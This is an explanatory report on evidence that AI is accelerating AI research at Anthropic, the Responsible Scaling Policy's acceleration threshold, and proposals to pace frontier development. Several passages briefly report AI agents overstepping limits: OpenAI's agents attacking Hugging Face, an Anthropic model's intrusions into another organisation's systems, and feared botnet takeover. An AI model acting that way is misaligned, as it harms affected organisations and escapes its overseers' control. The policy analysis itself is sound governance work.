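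Most of the METR team estimated that the pace of AI progress was "around twice" the old one for well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, which would mean AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one. They thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025, but were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

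Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers had seen "signs of life".

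Readers can debate the benchmark trend, but they have to rely on METR's account of most of the evidence about its cause and likely future. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the analysis behind that finding was also redacted.

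METR kept control of its methods and conclusions and took no payment for the work, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague reviewed that person's work. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down. Fast progress might please investors and alarm regulators, so it is hard to say which result Anthropic would have preferred.

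### From faster models to faster researchers

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have made the researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) calculates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Her calculation starts from effective compute. Since this is a product, the growth rates of its two factors add:

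$$g_{\text{effective compute}} = g_{\text{algorithms}} + g_{\text{training compute}}$$

Suppose training compute and algorithms each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, for a total of two. To double the total to four while training compute still contributes one, algorithms have to triple their contribution to three. If algorithms used to contribute two units and training compute one, doubling the total from three to six means algorithms have to go from two to five, a factor of 2.5. Cotra's range is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

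Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally:

$$\text{algorithmic progress} \propto \sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{experiment compute}}$$

If only labour speeds up, it has to speed up fourfold to double algorithmic progress and ninefold to triple it.

This step depends heavily on the square root, which is an exponent of 0.5 on labour. In the middle of the ranges that Kwa used for his simpler timelines model, the exponent was about 0.2. Doubling algorithmic progress would then take 32 times as much labour, and tripling it would take 243 times as much. However, Kwa's labour term covers adding more people, while Cotra's covers making the same people faster. She asks readers to imagine every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside. She doubts that Anthropic could have matched this speed-up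 by hiring any number of staff, because ten people can't get ten times as much done as one.

Finally, faster research uses up easy ideas sooner. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and computing power made up for new ideas becoming harder to find. Staff numbers still grow at roughly the old rate, so AI has to provide more and more help to keep progress at the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months of faster progress, AI would have to speed up labour about tenfold to maintain that pace, though she thinks the figure could be substantially higher or lower.

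This requirement can grow quickly. Suppose algorithms used to become three times as efficient each year and now improve at twice that rate. After six months they are 3 times as efficient as at the start, instead of 1.7 times, which puts research ahead of the old trend by a factor of 1.7. If further progress becomes harder in proportion, research effort has to be 1.7 times higher to compensate, which takes three times as much labour under the square-root rule. The original fourfold speed-up would then have to be twelvefold, and after a full year at the doubled pace, 36-fold.

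So Cotra's estimate of 10 is very sensitive to its inputs, and METR's uncertainty about the overall pace matters at least as much. If the true acceleration is 1.3 and AI is responsible for 80% of it, her first two steps give a labour speed-up of only about 2. If the true acceleration is 3, they give roughly 12 to 18.

### How far to trust what staff report

In October, Anthropic's employees estimated on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, a figure close to Cotra's. The estimates came from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated them as very loose evidence.

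People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd mentions a METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated the benefit. Anthropic's researchers reported an average speed-up of about 4x from Mythos Preview in the spring, but Ryan Greenblatt estimated that their labour productivity had really risen by 1.6x. Todd estimates that a 1.6x increase would speed up overall AI progress by only about 20%.

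Reviewers also criticised how Anthropic had gathered earlier answers. In May, METR (2026) judged that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and framing. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asked the company to disclose the question's wording and how long people had spent answering it.

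The growth in researchers' estimates may be more informative than the estimates themselves. In February, researchers estimated their average speed-up from Opus 4.6 at 2.5. If they have always exaggerated by the same factor, their real speed-up grew almost fivefold by October. But Anthropic collected the estimates in different ways, and people may exaggerate more as the tools become more impressive.

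Even a large exaggeration could still be consistent with METR's finding. Greenblatt's correction reduced 4 to 1.6, and reducing 12 in the same proportion gives about 5. By Cotra's formulas, a fivefold labour speed-up would make overall progress 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, before accounting for easy ideas running out. The square root that makes the required labour speed-up so large also reduces the effect of errors in the labour figure.

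### Speed-up that compounds and speed-up that fades

Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on two opposing effects. Better algorithms produce better AI, which speeds up research, but they also leave harder problems to solve. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model both effects. With the number of people and chips held fixed, a simple version of their model is

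$$g = g_0\left(\frac{A}{A_0}\right)^{s-h}$$

Algorithmic efficiency, *A*, starts at *A*<sub>0</sub>, and its growth rate, *g*, starts at *g*<sub>0</sub>. A 1% gain in efficiency speeds up research by *s*% through better AI but slows it by *h*% because the next ideas are harder to find.

If *s* is greater than *h*, each improvement makes the next one come faster. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration. If *s* is less than *h*, growth slows down unless people or chips are added from outside. Suppose efficiency is initially growing at a rate that would triple it in a year. The table shows how long successive tenfold improvements take:

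| *s* − *h* | First tenfold gain | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 36 months | 72 months | 144 months |
| 0 | 25 months | 25 months | 25 months |
| +0.3 | 18 months | 9 months | 5 months |

In the last row, efficiency would become infinite after about three years. Real algorithms can't be infinitely efficient, so eventually *s* must fall or *h* must rise.

A doubled pace does not show that *s* is greater than *h*. In practice companies keep adding researchers and chips, and this lets a weaker loop raise the pace to a new steady level. Each 1% gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of *s*/*h* per cent, which leads to another, and so on. When *s*/*h* is below 1, the gains add up to a finite total, and algorithmic progress settles at

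$$\frac{1}{1-s/h}$$

times its old rate. At *s*/*h* = 0.5, it doubles permanently without running away. A weaker loop would be enough to double it if training compute also keeps growing, since this improves AI too. METR's result is therefore compatible with either future.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to meet that threshold, switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

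To see whether AI was that useful, they took the fourfold speed-up that staff reported in the spring and spread it over the 16 points by which Opus 4.8 exceeds Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. This gives a gain of about 9% a point, or an *s*/*h* of 0.6. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Greenblatt's figure of 1.6 gives a gain of 3% a point and an *s*/*h* of only 0.2.

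These are averages over a period when AI's usefulness was rising quickly. Staff answers rose from 4 in the spring to 12 in October. If the model behind the October answer scored less than about seven points above the model behind the spring one, the gain was more than 15% per point, enough for self-sustaining acceleration on the staff's own figures. The real gain per point is probably smaller, because the same doubts about polls apply here and labour is only part of research effort. Cotra warns that if acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

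Even a loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Suppose training a model has two stages that each use half of the computing power, and AI can help improve only one of them. Cutting that stage's computing power to a tenth reduces the total to 55%. Cutting it to zero would reduce the total to 50%, so improving that stage can never make the whole process more than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting burst of progress a growth spurt. A spurt can also end because an algorithm is near its limit. For example, code that already uses chips at half their capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

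Experiments could be another limit. If researchers still need large experiments, AI that writes code instantly won't speed up their work much, because they will spend most of their time waiting for results. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how far extra labour can substitute for computing power in AI research, but the answer remains unclear. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill found none of the evidence for such bottlenecks overwhelming and could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

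The acceleration might also be confined to tasks whose results are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics. AI's benchmark scores could then rise much faster than the kinds of judgement that no benchmark measures. METR's doubled rate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how closely performance on them tracks wider abilities. A planner worried about cyberattacks would still care a great deal about such an acceleration, but one worried about political manipulation might learn less from it.

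### Reasons for doubt

Ramez Naam, a technology writer who usually expects fast progress, thinks the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research is far too weak to sustain itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that it would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger. He argues that real AI research is harder than the benchmarks, that progress takes exponentially more resources, and that companies may need better AI just to keep up the present pace.

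Naam published this on September 27, more than five weeks before METR's assessment, and one of his arguments was that there was no sign of acceleration. METR's finding weakens that argument and is also some evidence against his estimate. If the loop is a fifth to a tenth as strong as it needs to be, *s*/*h* is between 0.1 and 0.2, and algorithmic progress should settle only 11–25% above its old rate. Growth in training compute could raise that increase to about 60% at the top of his range, but Cotra infers that algorithmic progress has at least doubled.

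But if METR's low figure of 1.3 is right, the required increase in algorithmic progress is about 40%, which is consistent with Naam's numbers. He acknowledges that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and he wants better data.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a different objection. An intelligence explosion driven by software alone would require AI to become many orders of magnitude more efficient at using a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. One year of faster progress tests only a small part of that range. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that such an explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040.

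In the same discussion, Kokotajlo put the chance of the explosion above 50%. He expects AI's remaining weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, to disappear fairly quickly once AI automates its own research. Erdil thinks the evidence does not justify that much confidence. They agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different, and that even Erdil's was high enough to need a serious plan. For 2027, he expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and direct robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

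A jump in training compute could explain a short spurt of progress without any feedback loop. Todd considered this explanation in the spring, when Mythos had made about six months' worth of progress in two months on Anthropic's index. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as the previous model, which suggested that it was about five times as large. Training compute has typically grown four- or fivefold a year, so a company that increases it fivefold in one step gets about a year's growth early. The company then has to wait for its supply of chips to catch up, and progress returns to the old rate.

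METR's later evidence counts against this explanation, because newer internal models continued the faster trend and METR saw the figures for training compute. Its conclusion does not settle Tadepalli's suggestion that researchers have more compute for *experiments*, which is separate from training compute. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between safety and capabilities.

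### Data that would separate the views

If a jump in compute caused the acceleration, the index should return to its old slope. If the loop is weak, the pace should level off at perhaps twice the old pace while companies keep adding people and chips. If the loop is self-sustaining, the pace should keep rising even when growth in those inputs stops accelerating.

It will take time to tell from the index whether progress is speeding up further. For evenly spaced model releases, the error in a fitted growth rate is nearly three times as large over six months as over a year. METR needed about a year of scores to get an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the speedup, so another six months of scores alone could hardly show whether the pace had stayed at double the earlier rate or risen to 2.5 times that rate.

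Companies could settle the question sooner by publishing data on the inputs to AI progress. Cunningham and colleagues ask how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the laboratories, how research spending is divided among staff, experiments and AI assistance, and what share of technical advances AI produces. The cost of AI assistance is almost unknown, although OpenAI reported in July that its coding models' share of research compute had grown 100-fold in six months. A large share of compute would suggest that the company finds AI labour valuable compared with other uses of its chips.

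A laboratory could also give randomly chosen teams more AI labour, more experiment compute or both. If extra labour helps only when a team also gets extra compute, experiments are the bottleneck and the speed-up is likely to fade. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. Their answers would also be estimates, but unlike answers to a general question about personal productivity, they would address how much progress depends on labour and compute.

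### Planning with an uncertain rate

Suppose a dangerous ability used to double every seven months, and has sped up by the same factor as Anthropic's index. A safeguard that needs 21 months, including the margin, then has to start at very different levels depending on which of METR's figures is right:

| Speed-up | Doubling time | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 months | 1/8 of the threshold |
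| 1.3 times | 5.4 months | 1/15 |
| 2 times | 3.5 months | 1/64 |
| 3 times | 2.3 months | 1/512 |

With a threshold of 2,000 hours, the trigger for starting work is about 134 hours if the speed-up is 1.3 and 31 hours if it is 2. METR's November estimate of 40 hours, a working week, lies between them, so whether work should already have started depends on which speed-up is right. The direct trend in time horizons, a doubling every 3.6 months, supports the lower trigger.

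An estimate from one company may not apply to others. If the danger comes from whichever developer is ahead, the fastest company's rate of progress matters most, but the leader can change. Planners who average over the whole industry may miss an acceleration that begins at one company. The difference between METR's figures of 1.9 and 1.4 illustrates this.

Outsiders also learn the rate of progress late. In August, as Brinsa describes, Anthropic publicly reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. The private version of the same risk report gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. The public statement was also compatible with a much slower pace, and people outside the company could not tell until November how close the estimate was to 2.

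Anyone who relies on public information learns about new models late and has to include that delay in the margin. At a doubling time of 3.5 months, a three-month delay lowers the trigger from 1/64 of the threshold to about 1/116. Outside evaluators who see internal data as it comes in can remove much of the delay, provided they are free to publish the rate of progress even when the evidence behind it stays secret.

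## How are thresholds and speed limits written into AI safety rules?

An AI safety rule can work without a date in two ways. A trigger requires a developer to act once a measurement reaches a set level, such as AI progress at twice its old pace. A rate limit restricts how fast capabilities may grow, so that protection has time to keep up. Anthropic has had a trigger of this kind in its safety policy since before the summer of 2026, and in November it added a modest rate limit. Both are voluntary, and Anthropic largely judges its own compliance.

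### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 sets capability thresholds for several dangers, including biological weapons and misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. The threshold for automated research concerns recursive self-improvement. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress.

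A dramatic acceleration has to meet two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to grow at double the normal rate. The baseline is the fastest rate it saw, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much to research.
- The automation of research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that progress seems likely to speed up even more.

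Anthropic uses effective compute to illustrate a doubling in the rate of progress. If computing power and algorithms each improve threefold a year, effective compute grows ninefold a year. At double that rate, two years of progress would happen in one, and effective compute would grow 81-fold (9 × 9). Making researchers twice as productive would not be enough to double the rate, for the reasons that led Cotra to estimate a labour speed-up of about ten.

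Anthropic reworded this threshold in April and again in July. The July change deals with a case in which AI speeds up research while other sources of progress decline. If the rate of progress would have halved without AI, but AI keeps it at the old rate, then AI has doubled the pace compared with a world without it. The threshold is still not met, because nothing suggests that progress will accelerate. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

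Anthropic's original 2023 policy also had a safety buffer, a required sixfold gap in effective compute between the models it tested and a dangerous level. Anthropic dropped the fixed figure in October 2024 because it thought the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the gap should be. A sixfold buffer lasts about ten months if effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, and about five months if it grows 81-fold. The current policy has no warning level below the acceleration threshold, although Anthropic writes that adding one might be sensible.

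### Has Anthropic crossed it?

Anthropic's August risk report covers its models up to July 15, when the new wording was a week old. The public report put the speed-up from AI at less than 2, and METR derived 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. According to Brinsa, Anthropic thought its private estimate, just below 2, was more likely too high than too low. The rule puts 1.97 and 2 on opposite sides of its threshold, although they are the same result in practice.

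In its November review, METR thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's "early warning threshold". The policy has only one threshold for automated research, so METR probably meant that one. This doesn't conflict with METR's view that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, because models should cross a good threshold well before they become hazardous.

In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Within days, Cotra concluded from METR's separate assessment of the acceleration that the company appeared to have already crossed the threshold. METR's main public estimate was a speed-up of 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so the true figure is about as likely to be above 2 as below.

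Anthropic's policy does not specify whether the company must act only when it is confident that progress has doubled, or whenever it cannot rule a doubling out. An interval starting at 1.5 does not meet the first standard. Under the second, the company should have acted already, probably some months earlier. The choice of standard matters more here than measuring progress more precisely.

The choice of measure also matters. Anthropic's August report describes an unreleased system called Model 2. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz notes that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's capability index, or about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models could substitute for the company's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. He suspects that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and did not try to give it a wide range of skills. If so, a general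 index could miss progress in exactly the skills that speed up AI research.

### What crossing the threshold requires

Once Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold, it calls the model "highly capable". It must then get an outside review of any significantly redacted risk report that covers the model. It also plans to log and analyse all important activity in its AI development and to pursue ambitious security projects.

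Crossing the threshold does not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop or slow down. Its commitments to delay depend on what other companies are doing:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| All competitors with such a model, now or soon, can make strong safety arguments | Match their overall risk reduction, and delay as needed until it does |
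| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Anthropic's commitments to delay do not cover what may be the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and at least one has poor safeguards. Anthropic does write that it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases outside those commitments.

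Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy had a stricter, binary trigger, under which the company would stop training at a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic replaced this with more flexible responses, partly because an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". The old promise was weaker than it sounded, because Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments, as *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, points out.

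Anthropic argues for the change on the grounds that if careful developers stop, the least careful ones set the pace. This gives a company in the middle of the pack good reason to doubt that its own pause would help, but the argument is weaker for a company at the front, because its pause directly delays the most capable models. The table partly reflects this difference, but the commitment for a leader applies only when Anthropic has clear evidence that no other company is close, and companies don't usually share such evidence.

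### When a company judges its own trigger

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development should go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, learn of the decision afterwards. The report needs their approval only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk that other companies already create.

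The same two executives who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold can also propose changes to the policy, including moving the threshold. The board approves these changes after consulting the trust. Mowshowitz expects any leading company to move a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that looks harmless. He also expects a company to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even if it technically had not. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have made good release decisions so far, but he wants them to honour their thresholds even when doing so seems pointless, because a commitment is of little use if companies abandon it under pressure.

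Anthropic's revised threshold for new biological weapons shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge such changes. The Next Web reports that the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people who might build such weapons and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic says its models may give significant help but do not meet the new threshold. It also says the new wording fits the threat better, and Mowshowitz accepts that the wording describes a reasonable main scenario. But a company that only wanted to avoid crossing the old threshold could have made the same change.

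An outside reviewer could help, but Anthropic is required to get an outside review only after it has concluded that a model crossed the acceleration threshold. If it wrongly concludes that no model has, it doesn't have to get the review that might correct the mistake. In April, the trust gained the power to demand a review, but it had not used that power when the August report came out.

Anthropic has gone further than its policy requires by inviting METR to conduct reviews, and these have had some effect. In May, METR expected Anthropic to revise its public February report in the ways METR's updated review anticipated. In November, METR was able to publish its disagreement about the threshold, even though Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. METR can embarrass Anthropic but has no power to make it treat the threshold as crossed.

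Anthropic can also hold a model back from customers without slowing research. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company had no plans to release Model 2 but was not slowing development broadly. Withholding a model keeps the public from misusing it, but the feedback loop continues if the company's own researchers keep using it to build the next one.

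### Europe's duty to forecast

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary code that helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must define tiers of risk for their most advanced models and estimate when they expect to have a model beyond the highest tier that any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

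These forecasts supplement fixed triggers, such as a certain amount of time or training computation, at which signatories must run lighter tests. Forecasts of the next tier are also easier to check than forecasts of an AI takeover. Reaching the next tier is a nearer event and less likely to be a catastrophe, and the company has the best data on its own models. After a few tiers, regulators would have a small track record of each company's forecasts. But companies define their own tiers, so an estimate that the next tier is far off may only mean that the company set its threshold high.

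### The argument for pacing

Pacing limits the speed of AI development from the start, whereas a trigger limits it only after a measurement reaches a certain level. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive argued that companies must slow the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

Two developments had persuaded Amodei. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a group of more capable agents with the same faults could take over the internet with a lasting botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

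He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks. Studying them for such dangers would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Today's models fail in ways researchers can learn from, and he believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. His case depends on how much alignment research can achieve in that time, since a delay on its own only postpones a hazard.

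Amodei proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators lasting, employee-level access, and Anthropic immediately committed to doing so. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Such an agreement would need government support because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. Finally, he proposed that democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

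### A waiting period for new models

At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed measures for American law, including risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and limits on recursive self-improvement and the overall pace. The limit on self-improvement would make a company wait between having a new frontier model and using it to work on the next one. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, and cites Reuters' observation that this is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposes for the law.

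In August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) had proposed a much longer wait. Companies would automate AI research only with models that had finished training perhaps nine months earlier.

The effect of a wait depends on how quickly AI improves. In the table, AI's time horizon is assumed to double every 3.6 months and its contribution to research every five months, as Kokotajlo assumed for coding in August. The last column gives the largest number of model generations a year if each model finishes its wait before helping to build the next.

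| Wait | Growth in time horizon during the wait | Loss of AI's contribution to research | Most generations a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 9% | 6% | 26 |
| 60 days | 46% | 24% | 6 |
| 90 days | 77% | 34% | 4 |
| 9 months | 470% | 71% | 1 |

At today's pace, a 14-day wait would leave researchers working with a model two weeks out of date, but would hardly slow research. The wait would matter more in a runaway acceleration, in which AI might otherwise produce a better successor every few days. It would limit AI to 26 successors a year, although each could still be a large improvement. A 90-day wait would slow research noticeably now and restrict a runaway acceleration much more tightly.

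A wait also gives people time to examine a new model before it can influence its successor. Two weeks is enough to run many automated tests, but some faults take months to find. Anthropic, for example, took about seven months to discover one of its models' intrusions into another organisation's systems.

Anthropic has also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company is moving more than 100 staff to safety work, and quotes Amodei's view that a six-week delay is "very substantial". That may be true for a company in a close race, but six weeks is about a ninth of the shortest delay he hoped pacing would bring.

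### Caps on computing power

Rules can also limit the rate of progress by restricting its inputs, such as computing power. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a proposal from the AI Futures Project, would let companies keep all their chips but cap the share of computing power they use to make AI more capable at 15%. The rest would go to customers, safety research and other uses. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

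In one example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research, so a 15% cap would cut that amount by about three quarters. But the cap limits only the share, and the company's total computing power keeps growing. If the total grows fourfold a year, then after about 13 months 15% of it will equal the amount the company used for capabilities research before the cap, though the company would still be behind where it would have been without the cap. To hold back progress for longer, regulators would have to keep lowering the cap.

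Enforcement depends on knowing what the chips are used for, so Larsen and Dean want each company to log every job, classify it, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to verify. They admit that classification is difficult, because a safety experiment can also make a model more useful. They would therefore count towards the cap any job that improves capabilities, whatever its main purpose.

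Lifland and colleagues had suggested a way to avoid that judgement. Companies would devote at least 70% of their computing power to outside users and 25% to safety work, leaving at most 5% for everything else. They would also publish nearly all the code and results from the safety work. A company that used its safety share for secret capabilities research would clearly be breaking the publication rule, and if it published the research, its rivals would benefit too.

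They regard all such limits as imperfect substitutes for limiting the risk itself. Ideally, they would have independent assessors estimate each company's risk and the government set a ceiling, such as an existential risk below 1% a month. Over a year, that would allow a risk of about 11% (1 − 0.99¹²) from one company, slightly more than the 10% that Christiano gave for a takeover in the next year. A ceiling at that level would hardly constrain anyone, and nobody can show that an assessor who reports 0.9% is well calibrated. A cap on chips is a cruder rule, but auditors can check compliance by counting the chips.

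### Speed limits in law

Members of the US Congress have also written a discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, that would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The draft would also put government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

If the president signed the bill in January 2027, most of it would take effect in July 2028, long after the 6 to 12 months in which Amodei feared a botnet. At one doubling every 3.6 months, there would be five doublings in those 18 months, so legislators would have to pass the law when AI was at about 1/32 of the dangerous level for it to take effect in time. They would have to start even earlier to allow time for debate.

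Rules don't always need a long start-up period. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could make American companies slow down now with little preparation, for instance by temporarily requiring them to use all their computing power to serve customers. That would be easy to check and would stop almost all new training. They see it as a stopgap while officials prepare less blunt rules. A law could combine the two by setting a simple limit that starts at once and more precise rules that start 18 months later.

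### Objections to pacing

Anton Leicht objects in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that there is no agreed measure of pace. METR's work at Anthropic supports him, since its estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on which reasonable method was used. A regulator could hardly fine a company for exceeding a limit measured that imprecisely. Lifland and colleagues would use a combined benchmark score, keep some tests private so that companies can't train for them, and adjust the limits as scores came in. The other proposals avoid measuring pace and rely on facts an inspector can check, such as how many chips a company used or when a model finished training. These rules are easier to enforce, but a company with a much better algorithm could obey all of them and still advance very fast.

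Dave Karpf objects mainly to self-regulation, and others share his distrust. When Anthropic earlier called for a global mechanism to slow AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think the call was genuine and that Amodei wanted to keep going "full speed ahead". Since then Anthropic has delayed a model and let in evaluators, which is some evidence against that view. The sacrifice looks modest so far, and Parekh notes that the company's shares rose about 8% on the day it announced these steps. Amodei answers that voluntary action is a first step and that the rules should become law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that states should remain free to pass stricter laws and that complying with a federal law should not protect companies from being sued.

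The usual argument against slowing down is foreign competition. If American companies wait and Chinese ones don't, the most capable models may end up in the hands of a government that Amodei trusts less. He replies that the United States can hold China back in other ways, such as controls on chip exports, and has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Lifland and colleagues add that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which learn from the outputs of American models and could steal American companies' algorithms. These replies work best for short delays. During a longer pause, more of China's progress would come from its own research, and a delay longer than the American lead would need an agreement with China.

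Other critics think pacing is far too weak. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", and objects that when a company races to stay ahead so that others will copy its safety practices, it makes them race too. Larsen and Dean say the year gained by their own proposal would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use that year to agree on something more durable, such as an international slowdown.

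Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first or patients to wait longer for cures, and he believes that companies can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but he has not named a measurement that would trigger that decision.

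## How should effort be divided when the date could be near or far?

Nobody knows whether governments or companies will slow AI down. Meanwhile, a foundation has to choose between a project that could help next year and one that needs a decade, and a student has to decide whether to finish a doctorate. Triggers work well for protections that people can build on demand, but they are less useful for starting a new field of research or a career, which people have to do long before any measurement shows the need.

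### Broad timelines

In his essay for Forethought, Ord thinks everyone should have a wide probability distribution over when transformative AI will arrive, and that it is a mistake to argue about whether timelines are short or long. He contrasts two well-informed people. In January 2025, Amodei thought that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work was 2045. To settle on a narrow range of dates, we would have to be nearly certain that the experts who disagree with us see things less clearly than we do. Many of these experts are also very unsure. Ord's own distribution for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from three years to a hundred.

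In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland gives another reason for a long tail. If AGI has not arrived by the 2030s, he expects growth in computing power and in the number of researchers to slow a lot, which would also slow progress.

A wide distribution can have its centre anywhere, though, and several experts have moved their dates since Ord published his essay in March 2026. Suppose we give equal weight to two forecasters of AI that beats top experts. One gives it a 50% chance of arriving before 2028, the middle of the range that Lifland and colleagues gave in November, and the other gives it 4%. The average is 27%, whereas Ord's curve gave transformative AI only a 10% chance within three years. Anyone who follows his method should therefore have raised their near-term probabilities since March. How much is less clear, because many of the people who moved their dates in November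 were responding to the same METR assessment. Mowshowitz thinks they moved in the right direction but should have made much of the change months earlier, and he worries that some are now overreacting.

Ord warns officials against treating uncertainty as permission to believe the most convenient date. He compares this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and carries on as normal because the experts also find it credible that it won't. In an interview in the summer of 2026, he took the comparison further. The town needs an evacuation plan because the volcano might erupt within a year, which is too soon to build earthworks that would divert the lava. But if the town makes only that plan and the eruption comes ten years later, it will have wasted the time it had to build them.

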